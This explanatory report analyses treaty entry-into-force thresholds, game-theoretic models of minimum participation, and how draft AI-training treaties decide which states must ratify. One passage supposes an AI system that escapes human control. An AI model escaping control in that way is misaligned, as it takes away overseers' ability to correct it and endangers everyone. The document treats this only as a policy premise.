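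The OECD's anti-bribery convention met its conditions for entry into force before the deadline of 31 December 1998, so its signatories did not need the fallback rule. Five of the ten largest exporters had to ratify, and those five had to account for at least 60 percent of the ten's combined exports. Japan, Germany, the United States and the United Kingdom ratified in the last three months of 1998. Together they had just over 60 percent of the exports but were one country short. The ratification record in the OECD's *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions* (2024) shows that Canada ratified on 17 December. The convention took effect sixty days later, on 15 February 1999, the day after Canada's own law against foreign bribery came into force.

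OECD members had already agreed in 1997 to seek the necessary laws by the end of 1998, so the rush in December may owe as much to that promise as to the deadline in Article 15. The United States had little reason to hold back in any case, because it had banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977 and wanted their competitors to face the same rule.

### How Russia became decisive in Kyoto

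Officials published a table of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions with the *Kyoto Protocol* to apply its entry-into-force condition of 55 parties and 55 percent of emissions. The United States had the largest share at 36.1 percent, followed by Russia at 17.4, Japan at 8.5 and Germany at 7.4.

A veto took more than 45 percent, so no country had one when the negotiators finished. In 2001 President George W. Bush withdrew US support. If we treat the United States as certain to stay out, the calculation becomes:

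100 − 36.1 = 63.9 percent still available

63.9 − 55 = 8.9 percent that could still be lost

Any country with more than 8.9 percent of the emissions could now block the protocol alone. Russia had almost twice that, and if it had stayed out too, the rest would have reached only 46.5 percent. Japan, with 8.5 percent, fell just short of a veto until Australia, with 2.1 percent, also decided not to ratify. That lowered the blocking threshold to 6.8 percent, so Japan could block the protocol too.

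Once states with a combined share *r* have refused to join a treaty with threshold *q*, any remaining state whose share exceeds 1 − *q* − *r* has a veto. A drafter who checks for vetoes only at signature will miss those that later refusals create. Russia gained a veto over the Kyoto Protocol when the United States decided not to ratify, even though the threshold, the base and Russia's share had not changed.

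Japan and the European Union's members ratified in 2002, and by that May the required 55 parties had ratified. The protocol's entry into force ultimately depended on Russia, as the legal scholar Douma notes, and Russia did not submit its ratification until 18 November 2004, two and a half years later. This started the final ninety days before entry into force, according to a UN climate secretariat statement that Scoop published as *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005* (2004).

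Russia's best-documented gain was in forest credits. At a conference in Marrakesh in late 2001, the parties granted Russia's request and adopted a formal decision that almost doubled the credit it could claim each year for managing its forests, from 17.63 to 33 million tonnes of carbon. The American withdrawal had by then strengthened Russia's bargaining position. But Russia waited three more years to ratify, so the credits alone were not enough to persuade it.

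The better-known story concerns Russia's bid to join the World Trade Organization (WTO). In May 2004 the European Union (EU) and Russia agreed on terms for Russian membership. President Putin then said that the EU had met Russia halfway on the WTO and that this was bound to help Russia's position on Kyoto. Russia ratified within six months. Putin's words and the timing make a connection likely, but neither side published an agreement that made either step conditional on the other. Russia did not become a WTO member until 2012.

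Russia also stood to gain from the protocol itself. Its limit was set at its 1990 emissions level, and its emissions had since fallen by about a third as Soviet industry collapsed, so it would have spare allowances to sell. But it had won that limit in 1997, before it had a veto, and the allowances were worth less once the United States, the largest likely buyer, had left. Russia probably used its position to get concessions, but it is much harder to know how much it would have received without a veto.

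The protocol's first targets covered 2008 to 2012, so the long wait for entry into force left less than three years to prepare for them. Entry into force also did not improve the targets. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that Kyoto's emission limits were too generous and that a replacement would have to enforce both participation and compliance.

### Paris keeps the number and changes the base

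The Paris Agreement of 12 December 2015 kept Kyoto's thresholds of 55 parties and 55 percent of emissions, but Article 21 applied the percentage to the whole world's estimated greenhouse gas emissions instead of industrialized countries' carbon dioxide. China accounted for 20.1 percent of this total and the United States for 17.9 percent. Their combined 38 percent was still below the 45 percent needed to block entry into force.

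The new base also made the agreement much more likely to enter into force if a state refused to join. Without the United States, the others would have had 82.1 percent and could have lost another 27.1 percentage points and still met the threshold. No remaining state had that large a share, so none could have blocked entry into force on its own, as Russia had been able to.

The negotiators calculated world emissions from the latest figures that governments had reported by the day of adoption. This saved them from arguing over estimates, but the figures came from different years. China's was for 2005, and its emissions had grown greatly since. Up-to-date figures would have given China a larger share, though still not a veto.

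China and the United States both joined the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016. India followed on 2 October, and a group that included the European Union took the total past 55 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions on 5 October. The agreement entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption.

The agreement's limited obligations made this easier. Each country must set its own emissions target and take measures toward it, but is not legally obliged to reach it. President Obama could therefore join without the Senate's consent, which had been an obstacle for the Kyoto Protocol. Governments also hurried because the US presidential election was four days after the agreement took effect, and one candidate, Donald Trump, had promised to leave it. Once the agreement was in force, no party could give notice of withdrawal for three years.

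This helped only for a time. *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes that the United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. A threshold can delay a treaty's entry into force until large countries join, but it doesn't prevent them from leaving later.

### What separates the quick cases from the slow ones

The table puts the five treaties side by side. For the bribery convention, the time runs from signature, and for the others from adoption.

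| Treaty | Condition | Base | Share needed for a veto (percent) | Largest shares (percent) | Veto holders at the outset | Fallback | Time to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT, 1947 | 85 percent, no count | Members' external trade | Over 15 | UK 25.7, US 25.2 | UK, US | Provisional application | Never |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 11 parties, two-thirds | World consumption of the chemicals, 1986 | Over 33.3 | US and European Community, about 30 each | None, but both needed in practice | None; a later start if unmet by 1989 | 15½ months |
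| Anti-Bribery Convention, 1997 | 5 of the top 10 exporters, 60 percent | The ten's exports, 1990–96 | Over 40 | US 19.7, Germany 17.5 | None | Any two ratifying signatories, from 1999 | 14 months |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 parties, 55 percent | Industrialized countries' CO₂, 1990 | Over 45 | US 36.1, Russia 17.4 | None; Russia after the US refusal | None | 7 years 2 months |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 parties, 55 percent | World greenhouse gas emissions, latest reported | Over 45 | China 20.1, US 17.9 | None | None | Under 11 months |

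The size of the threshold is a poor guide to how quickly a treaty enters into force. Kyoto and Paris both used 55 percent, but Kyoto took about eight times as long. The Montreal Protocol set a higher threshold than either and met it in time to enter into force on the earliest date its text allowed. GATT set the highest threshold and never met it, though it would have missed almost any threshold.

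A better measure may be the room left after the largest state refuses, which is 1 − *q* minus that state's share. Paris had about 25 points of room and the bribery convention about 20, and these were the two quickest to enter into force. Kyoto had 9 points, and GATT and the TPP had negative room. The Montreal Protocol was an exception, since it had only about 3 points and still entered into force quickly. Its largest consumers wanted the treaty, so it didn't need room for a large state to refuse.

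The burden of the obligations looks like the strongest explanation for why large states refuse to join. In the three cases where the treaty took effect quickly, the United States ratified before the threshold was met. It already had a law against foreign bribery, it could choose its own target under the Paris Agreement, and it expected the ozone treaty to cost little compared with the damage it would prevent. Kyoto would have required large cuts in American emissions while China and India had no limits.

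*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) compares the treaties on ozone depletion and climate change. Both problems involve gases that stay in the atmosphere for a very long time, and no country can solve either alone. Yet the United States led on ozone and refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol. Sunstein attributes much of this difference to American estimates of costs and benefits, which strongly favored the Montreal Protocol and counted against Kyoto. The comparison is useful because it holds so much constant, including the country, but it covers only two treaties, and a government's estimate of a treaty's cost partly reflects whether it wants to join.

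The effect of a fallback seems to depend on who can use it, though there is only one example of each kind. Governments that had not ratified GATT could apply it provisionally and get nearly everything that ratification would have given them. The bribery convention's fallback was open only to governments that had ratified, so it made holding out less effective and gave the holdouts nothing. Asking only whether a treaty had a fallback is therefore misleading.

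Five treaties are too few to settle which explanation is right, because there are almost as many explanations as treaties and they overlap. Between Kyoto and Paris, negotiators both changed which emissions counted toward the threshold and lightened the obligations, so nobody can say which change had more effect. Negotiators also usually have a good idea of who is likely to ratify when they choose a threshold, and they may accept a demanding one because they expect to meet it, as the American official did at Montreal. A high threshold that is met quickly may therefore show only that the negotiators correctly predicted who would ratify.

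Statistical work on larger numbers of treaties helps with one of the four explanations. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, analyzed more than 200 global environmental treaties to see which features were associated with countries joining. Treaties with specific obligations had lower participation, which fits the contrast between Kyoto and Paris. Monitoring and enforcement provisions were not associated with lower participation, and treaties that offered assistance to their members had higher participation. The monitoring result is mildly encouraging for a treaty on AI training, which would need intrusive monitoring, but a ceiling on the size of a training run is a very specific obligation, the kind associated with lower participation. The study also counts each country equally, so it can show what makes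 a typical government more likely to join, but a weighted condition may depend on one or two atypical governments.

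## Why would states bind themselves only if enough others join?

A government can want a treaty and still prefer that other countries carry it out. If enough of them cut their emissions or hold back a dangerous technology, it benefits without having to do the same. Economists call such benefits public goods, because no country can be excluded from them and one country's benefit doesn't reduce what is available to others. There is no world government to make states contribute, so a treaty has to make joining worthwhile for each state. An entry-into-force threshold, which economists usually call a minimum participation rule, can help do that.

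### Ten states and one treaty

In a simple model with ten identical states, each state that restrains itself loses 4 units and gives all ten states, itself included, a benefit of 1 unit. If *k* states restrain themselves, each of them nets *k* − 4 and each outsider gets *k*.

| States that restrain themselves | Each member nets | Each outsider gets | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 6 |
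| 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 54 |
| 10 | 6 | no outsiders | 60 |

With no threshold, nobody joins. A state gains 1 from its own restraint and gives up 4, so joining leaves it 3 worse off whatever the others do. All ten end up with 0, although each would have 6 if they all joined. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off than cooperation would.

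Now suppose the treaty needs all ten ratifications. If nine states have ratified, the tenth gets 6 by ratifying and 0 by staying out. If fewer than nine of the others have ratified, a state that ratifies loses nothing, because the treaty does not take effect. Ratifying is never worse than staying out and is sometimes better, so all ten have reason to ratify, and each nets 6.

With a threshold of five, if four states have ratified, a fifth can join, so that each member nets 1, or refuse and get 0. A sixth state would net 2 by joining but gets 5 by staying out, so ratification stops at five. By the definitions in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), this coalition is internally stable, because no member gains by leaving, and externally stable, because no outsider gains by joining.

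Both treaties are stable because the coalition is just large enough for the treaty to take effect, so every member is pivotal, meaning the treaty would fail without it. A member considering leaving must therefore compare membership with having no treaty, not with free-riding on the others' efforts. If six states ratified under a threshold of five, none would be pivotal, and each would do better by dropping out.

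*The Making of International Environmental Agreements* (2005) models ratification as a conditional commitment that lapses if too few others make it. In earlier models without a threshold, agreements among more than three countries tended to be unstable. With a threshold, much larger agreements can enter into force, including one that covers every country, and the threshold determines how many countries join.

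A participation threshold does not determine which states join. Ten states can form a group of five in 252 ways, and every state would rather be outside the group. In *Not It*, McEvoy studied coalitions that players could opt out of and found that players rushed to opt out when free riding was more profitable. A government that announces early that it will never ratify may be doing the same.

A weighted condition limits which groups of states can bring a treaty into force. *Cooperation in Threshold Public Projects with Binary Actions* (2021) defines a minimal group as one that reaches the threshold but would fall short if any member left. If no participant's contribution is too large for its reward, every such group is an equilibrium, however unequal its members. In the earlier example of states A, B, C and D, the minimal groups at 85 percent are A and B with either C or D. The treaty therefore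 can't enter into force without both A and B, but C and D can each wait for the other to ratify.

### Would the others really give up?

A threshold of ten deters each state from refusing through the threat that the other nine will then abandon restraint too. If one refuses anyway, the treaty does not enter into force and every state gets 0. The remaining nine could then write a new treaty for nine states and net 5 each. A state that expects them to do that expects 9 from refusing and 6 from joining, so the threat no longer deters it. Governments do renegotiate in this way, as the eleven remaining TPP countries did when they wrote the CPTPP.

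The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, accepts this objection. It writes in *International Climate Change Agreements* that the threat will lack credibility in the vast majority of cases. It adds that treaties usually end up with more parties than their thresholds require. Those treaties would have entered into force without the extra parties, so the extra parties must have joined for another reason.

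The threat is more believable in small groups. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the economist Scott Barrett explains that a punishment works only if it is severe enough to deter the refuser and the states that impose it are better off doing so than not. Suppose there are only two states, and each one's restraint costs it 4 and brings both of them 3. If both restrain themselves, they net 2 each. If one refuses, the other would lose 1 by carrying on alone, so it will stop. In the ten-state game, nine states would each have to give up 5 to punish one. Barrett's real-world example is the Kyoto Protocol, which the other countries carried out after the United States had refused to join.

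The objection is strong, but it assumes that the second treaty will come about. Let *p* be the chance that it does, and suppose that everyone gets 0 if it doesn't. Refusing is then worth 9*p*, which is more than 6 only if *p* is above two-thirds. A state that refuses therefore has to be fairly confident that the governments it has just let down will still agree on a second treaty. They may disagree over the new text, and each may need its parliament's approval again.

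The nine remaining states have the same incentive to refuse that broke up the ten-state treaty. A member of the nine-state treaty nets 5, but if it refuses and the other eight go ahead, it gets 8. Refusals could continue until only five states were left. A first refuser that foresaw this would expect 5, which is less than the 6 it turned down. How far the refusals would go depends on how far ahead governments look, which can't be calculated from these payoffs.

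They would probably stop at five because four states gain nothing from restraint, so the threat to abandon a five-state treaty is credible. But in this game, the treaty with the most credible threat is also the least valuable. It produces a total gain of 30, half of what all ten states could have had.

A threshold can also be useful without deterring anyone. In the original game, a state that restrains itself first loses 3 unless others follow. Under a threshold of five, it can ratify early at no risk because it owes nothing until four others have joined. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) presents participation rules as a response to this uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate. The IPCC likewise suggests that the clause may coordinate governments more than it gives them an incentive to join. Japan's early ratification of the TPP fits this account better than the one based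 on threats.

If the threshold only coordinates, the treaty needs another way to deal with free riders. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 it also compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying. Barrett credits this combination with promoting developing countries' participation. Trade restrictions are also a more credible threat, since members can stop trading in one group of chemicals while still protecting the ozone layer.

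### Choosing the threshold

In *Creating a good atmosphere*, Black, Levi and de Meza (1993) examined minimum participation in a treaty on greenhouse gases. They found that the best ratification level is reasonably robust to changes in circumstances, which is reassuring for drafters who have to guess at costs and benefits. They also found that a large number of countries may improve a treaty's prospects.

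The second finding seems to conflict with Barrett's point about small groups, but both could be right in this game. A refuser has more to lose with twenty states than with ten. Full participation is worth 16 to each state and a refuser could hope for 19, so it would have to be 84 percent sure of a replacement treaty before refusing was worthwhile, up from 67 percent. But the remaining nineteen would net 15 each from a replacement, three times what the remaining nine would get in the ten-state game, so they are more likely to write one and the refuser is less likely to lose out.

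*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) uses a three-stage game to explain why governments that expect to be tempted to free-ride would agree to a threshold. Countries first settle the threshold, then decide whether to join, and then choose their policies. The threshold holds together a coalition of some of the countries, with just enough members to meet it. An earlier version of the paper (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003) uses this result to explain why all countries often agree on a threshold even when some of them don't intend to sign. In the ten-state game, a state that plans to stay out gets 5 if the others are bound by a threshold of five, and nothing if there is no treaty. Its support for the clause during negotiations is therefore poor evidence that it will ratify.

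The choice between counting and weighting matters only when states are unequal. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) shows that, in a model where countries join freely, a country gains from joining only if the other members' combined population is at most twice its own. A coalition of equal-sized countries can therefore have at most three members. When sizes differ, small countries have little to gain from joining and much to lose, while larger ones can gain more.

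In *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, Weikard, Wangler and Freytag study how unequal countries choose a participation rule when membership is open to all. They define the threshold as a level of either membership, which corresponds to counting states, or contribution, which corresponds to weighting them. The two are equivalent when states are equal, because any half of the states then holds half the weight.

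A count condition and a weighted condition can give different results if three of the ten states merge into one large state. The large state gives up 12 by restraining itself, contributes three units of restraint instead of one, and values each unit at 3. Restraining itself alone would leave it with a net loss of 3, so it still faces the dilemma. For the seven small states that remain, the losses and benefits of restraint are the same as before. The table compares a count condition of five states with a weighted condition of 80 percent of all possible restraint.

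| | Count: any five of the eight states | Weighted: 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Who ratifies | Five small states | The large state and five small ones |
| Units of restraint | 5 | 8 |
| Each small member nets | 1 | 4 |
| Each small outsider gets | 5 | 8 |
| The large state gets | 15 | 12 |
| Everyone together | 30 | 48 |

The large state could be one of the five under the count condition, but it would much rather let five small states bind themselves. The weighted condition removes that option, because the small states together hold only 70 percent of the weight, too little to meet it. This leaves the large state worse off than under the count condition and all the other states better off.

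That result again assumes that the others won't go ahead without the large state. If it refuses, the seven small states can write their own treaty and net 3 each, and the large state gets 21 without joining. A weighted condition can give a state a formal veto, but the veto is effective only if the others have no treaty worth making without that state.

Research on voting gives another reason to doubt that size is the right weight. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power* considers committees of unequal groups that cooperate voluntarily. Weights proportional to each group's stake are efficient, but to keep every group in, the committee has to give extra weight to those with the least incentive to cooperate, and may have to give some of them a veto. A similar problem applies to ratification thresholds, although they aren't voting rules. GDP and computing power measure a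 state's size, but a treaty may need to win over a reluctant state more than a large one.

### Six players and a vote

McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested minimum participation rules on 72 people, in twelve groups of six that each played twenty rounds. In every round the players first voted on how many members a coalition would need, and the most popular number won. For sixty seconds they could see one another's votes and change their own. Each player then decided whether to join, and if too few joined, nobody contributed. While deciding, players could see how many of the others had joined, refused or not yet chosen, so they knew when a decision was pivotal.

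In the basic version, each of the six players in a group started with 10, and a contribution cost 10. In half of the groups, every contribution gave all six players 4.5 each, so the group did best if everyone joined, which left each player with 27. In the other half, contributions after the third added nothing, so the best outcome was a coalition of three, which left each member with 13.5 and each outsider with 23.5.

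The minimum membership rule worked well when the group needed everyone. Groups chose a threshold of six in 86 of 120 rounds, and the full coalition formed in 82 of those 86. Players formed a coalition of some size in 85 percent of all rounds and earned an average of 87.5 percent of the maximum. McEvoy and colleagues compare this with earlier experiments that had similar incentives but no such rule, where the figures ranged from 22 to 60.5 percent.

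When three members were enough, players formed a coalition in only 47.5 percent of rounds and earned 68.7 percent of the maximum. Groups chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but no coalition formed in 31 of those. In 18 of these failures, the players who refused to join had voted for three themselves. Each gave up 3.5, since members earned 13.5 and players without a coalition earned 10. Other groups required all six players to join, although the last three contributions were wasted.

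A player who cares only about money would do neither. McEvoy and colleagues explain both choices by a dislike of inequality, since some people would rather earn less than watch others profit from their contribution. They suggest that real treaties may set inefficiently high thresholds for the same reason. States bound by a treaty on AI training could likewise resent a threshold that leaves some developers' home states free to continue, even if they would gain from the treaty themselves.

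The experiment is less informative about weighted conditions, because every player counted equally toward the threshold. In half of the groups, some players earned 5 from each contribution and others earned 4, which made no significant difference to how often coalitions formed. But the gap between the United States and Brunei is far larger. The experiment also did not directly test the credibility objection, because the remaining players could not write a second treaty when someone blocked the first.

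It also assumed that members would comply. In an earlier experiment, McEvoy (2008) let members break their commitments and made them pay for enforcement. Members contributed less as a result, partly because so many cheated. Average contributions rose significantly when the coalition could form only if everyone joined.

### When a single outsider is enough

So far we have assumed that each state's restraint adds the same amount to a common total. Barrett calls this kind of benefit a summation good, and his examples include cuts in greenhouse gases. It doesn't matter where the cuts take place, and a treaty without one country still does some good. Other benefits depend on the weakest link, the country that contributes least. A disease is not eradicated while it survives anywhere, and a pathogen released in one country puts all the others at risk.

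Suppose that restraint in the ten-state game still lowers a state's payoff by 4, but each state now gets 10 if all ten restrain themselves and nothing if even one does not. If nine have joined, the tenth nets 6 by joining and 0 by refusing, even with no threshold, so it no longer gains by free-riding. The danger is that one state restrains itself, another doesn't, and the first loses 4. Economists call this an assurance game.

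A threshold of ten removes that danger. A threshold of nine would be worse than no treaty, because it could bind nine states to give up 4 each while the tenth undid the benefit. The credibility objection also disappears, since nine states that get nothing from restraint really will abandon it. But the last state to ratify can demand a lot, because each of the other nine would give up to 6 to bring it in, and a state that won't accept the treaty on any terms can keep it from taking effect.

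Even a weakest-link problem with a good solution can be hard to solve, as the campaign to eradicate smallpox showed. Barrett cites estimates that eradication cost about $100 million more than continued control and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. He concludes that coordination should have been enough, because the last country to eliminate the disease would also have ended its own need to vaccinate. Yet the campaign nearly failed because some poor countries couldn't afford their part and voluntary donations were small. Barrett doubts that a treaty is the right instrument for weakest-link goods, since it would need every state to join and states are free to stay out.

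Limits on AI training could belong to either type. If the danger grows with the number of developers racing one another, every state that holds back helps a little, and a treaty can be useful even if it starts with only most of them. If the danger is a single system that escapes human control, one developer outside the treaty may be enough to cause it. Researchers also disagree about the underlying game. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites one analysis that finds a prisoners' dilemma under some assumptions and an assurance game under others, and another that treats the race to superintelligence as a problem of trust.

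In a middle case, a capable outsider might undo the benefit but is not certain to. Suppose nine states join and the tenth has a chance *r* of undoing it. Each member's expected gain is 10(1 − *r*) − 4, which is positive if *r* is below 60 percent. With two such outsiders acting independently, each one's chance would have to be below about 37 percent for the gain to stay positive. The threat to abandon the treaty is credible only above these thresholds, because below them the members would rather carry on without the outsider, and the outsider knows it.

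For a weighted condition, the important quantity is the smallest share of the total weight with which a single outsider could undo the benefit. Call it *m*. The treaty must not start without any state that holds *m* or more, so each of those states needs a veto. Since a veto takes a share above 1 − *q*, the drafters must set

*q* > 1 − *m*

If states outside the treaty need 20 percent of the weight to undo its benefit, the TPP's 85 percent threshold is high enough. If they need only 5 percent, the threshold must be above 95 percent, because at 85 percent three states with 5 percent each could stay out. If they need only 1 percent, it must be above 99 percent, and a few small states that pose no danger could then block the treaty together. No threshold can bring in a capable state that the drafters left out of the base.

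The value of *m* may also fall over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development between two rival countries, either of which could secretly break it. As computing power grows, a secret project needs less time to catch up with the frozen frontier, which leaves the other side less time to respond. In one of the paper's examples, the two countries can sustain cooperation only through month 18.9. A threshold that is high enough when governments sign could be too low by the time they have ratified.

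## What do proposed limits on AI training say about who must join?

Governments have not yet negotiated a treaty that limits AI training, but researchers have drafted several. The drafts cover computing thresholds, chips and inspections in great detail. They include far less about which states must ratify before the limits apply, and they differ on that question.

### A lower ceiling takes more members to hold

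*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023, most of which would regulate models that take more than a set amount of computation to train. The lowest threshold in the review is 10²¹ FLOP, from a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, and the highest is 10²⁵, from the campaign group PauseAI. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty starts at 10²³, and a proposal by Robert Trager and others starts at 10²⁴. Domestic thresholds have tended to be higher. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models above 10²⁵, while President Biden's executive order on AI required reports above 10²⁶.

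The choice of threshold also affects how many states could cross it. At full speed, one H100 performs about 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in thirty days. Dividing each threshold by that figure gives the number of H100s needed to reach it in a month. Costs are at 2025 prices.

| Line (FLOP) | Where it appears | H100s needed to reach it in thirty days | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti and Wasil | Fewer than 1 | $31,000 for one |
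| 10²³ | Bilge | 39 | $1.2 million |
| 10²⁴ | Trager and others; the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 390 | $12 million |
| 10²⁵ | PauseAI; EU AI Act | 3,900 | $120 million |
| 10²⁶ | Biden's executive order | 39,000 | $1.2 billion |

Real training runs need more chips than this, but even if the number tripled, almost any government and many companies could afford to break a ban set at 10²⁴. Far fewer could reach 10²⁶. A low treaty ceiling will therefore hold everywhere only if nearly every state enforces it at home.

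But a state that exceeds the ceiling does not necessarily undo the treaty's benefit. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it produces a dangerous model. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times their ceiling. An outsider that went slightly over the ceiling might therefore get a model no more dangerous than ones already in use. The share of computing power an outsider would need to undo the treaty's benefit, called *m* in the previous section, is probably much larger than the share it would need to exceed the ceiling.

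That gap would shrink as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, three years from now 390 chips could do what takes more than 10,000 today. Their draft therefore also bans some research into better algorithms. The ban would have to work in every country with capable researchers, including countries with hardly any chips, which would barely count toward a condition weighted by GDP or computing power.

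### A council of two

Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must cover all countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

Their plan starts with the United States and China, which they call "essential stakeholders". They expect a coalition led by these two governments to attract nearly every other state through its influence and through benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure. Where those fail, the coalition would use economic sanctions. Only parties could own or operate AI chips that might be used to build superintelligence. The Montreal Protocol put similar pressure on non-parties by restricting trade with them, but a country can replace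 CFCs more easily than advanced chips.

The draft goes much further than trade and would, as a last resort, let parties sabotage or bomb facilities where anyone, including a non-party, was trying to build superintelligence. The parties would agree not to treat such an attack as aggression, but that promise would bind only them, because under the Vienna Convention a treaty can't impose duties on a state that hasn't consented to it. To justify attacking a non-party, Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defense in the United Nations Charter, which they argue may have to cover pre-emptive action. A state outside the treaty would be unlikely to accept that reading, especially if it had nuclear weapons.

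The United States and China would also run the agreement. They would be the only initial members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each could veto decisions of the technical body that manages the rules. They could amend the agreement without a vote of the other parties and admit other states to the council. Inspectors from both countries would have to give written approval on site before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could begin anywhere in the coalition.

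Such an agreement could not function without both the United States and China. Yet none of the draft's fifteen articles is devoted to entry into force, although the last one covers withdrawal. Scher and colleagues present the text as an illustration and leave many details for negotiators to settle. If negotiators signed it as written, the Vienna Convention's default rule would apply, and the treaty would enter into force only once every negotiating state had consented to be bound. That rule would be sensible if only the United States and China were negotiating, but risky if thirty governments were.

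The draft doesn't ban models created before the treaty enters into force, but it counts any later training of them as "post-training" and limits it to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the ceiling for new models. Developers would therefore have a reason to finish their largest training runs before the treaty took effect, and a trigger that took years to meet would give them more time to do so.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would make it hard for it to become a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by its principles, and it accepts international inspections through an agreement that includes the United States. A similar pledge could bring Taiwan's factories under the AI agreement, but it would not be a ratification, so drafters would have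 to decide separately whether it counted toward a threshold.

### A council of fifteen

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), shares much of this text and sets the same limits on training. But it spreads power much more widely, through a new body called the International Superintelligence Agency.

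| | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | The United States and China at first | The UN Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected states |
| Decisions | Consensus | Usually a majority, with one vote each |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve in writing | The agency reviews them, and approval is automatic if it does not respond in 30 days |
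| Budget | Paid by council members | Paid by all parties |

No state has a veto on this larger council, and two-thirds of its members make a quorum, so the ten elected states could hold a valid meeting without any of the five permanent members. The agency could therefore legally start work without the United States or China, whereas the two-member council could not.

The council's design would let the treaty start early, but the danger described in the annotations gives governments little reason to want that. According to the annotations, a single superintelligence built by a state outside the treaty would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. If so, limits on training are a weakest-link problem, and a treaty that started without the leading developers would give its members little protection.

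The permanent members are also an awkward fit. The United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom hold their Security Council seats because of the outcome of the Second World War. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands all matter more to the supply of advanced chips than Russia does, but they would have to compete for elected seats. But the five permanent members are all recognized nuclear powers, so they would be especially hard to coerce if they stayed out. Scher and colleagues write that these five will join only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

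### Starting with any two states

Miotti and Wasil's 2023 draft is the clearest about entry into force. It bans AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires regulation of those above 10²¹, and is open to every state. It would enter into force 60 days after any two states had ratified it.

Two states without large data centers could bring the treaty into force, which would do no harm but very little good. A large state that ratifies early faces a greater problem. If the United States ratified first, ratification by any country other than China would bind the United States and leave China free. The United States could withdraw, but only after six months' notice, which is about as long as Scher and colleagues think an American pause would take to erase the country's lead over China.

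The two governments could avoid this by ratifying on the same day, as they did when they joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016. A threshold of two would work well if they coordinated in this way. Otherwise, each would have reason to wait for the other, and the clause would not reassure whichever ratified first.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "Conditional AI Safety Treaty" that would let developers train models above a computing threshold if they accepted audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This is a lighter obligation than a flat ban on training above the threshold, at least until the institutes order a pause, so reluctant governments might find it easier to accept.

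A network of institutes also favors the places that already have an institute. The paper lists the United Kingdom, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada as having set up safety institutes or similar bodies by early 2025. It does not list China. A network that started with those seven would be a group of mostly friendly governments. Yet the paper argues for an international agreement partly because competition between states could lead them to neglect safety, and the most intense AI competition is between the United States and China. A trigger based on the existing institutes could therefore be met without easing the rivalry that the treaty is supposed to address.

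Governments have, however, adopted a different kind of AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in 2024. The convention requires governments to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit training. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. This is a count condition with a regional minimum, which Andorra, Iceland and San Marino could meet by themselves.

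Such a low threshold suits a human rights treaty. If Iceland protects its residents from a discriminatory algorithm, they benefit even if no large country does the same. A limit on training in Iceland would not protect them in this way, because a dangerous system built abroad could still harm them. The convention shows that governments can agree on binding rules for AI, but its condition for entry into force is a poor model for a treaty that depends on a few powerful states.

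None of these texts weights ratifications by GDP or computing power, and no published proposal for an AI treaty appears to. One likely reason is that the drafters have concentrated on how to detect violations. Another may be that drafters who require both the United States and China to join have little need for a percentage to bring them in. Weighting becomes more attractive if drafters also want a substantial share of the other countries with large amounts of computing power to join, without giving any one of them a veto.

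### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official dialogue on AI under the current arrangements in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, the trade talks led to agreement on several economic issues, but the ministry gave no separate results for AI.

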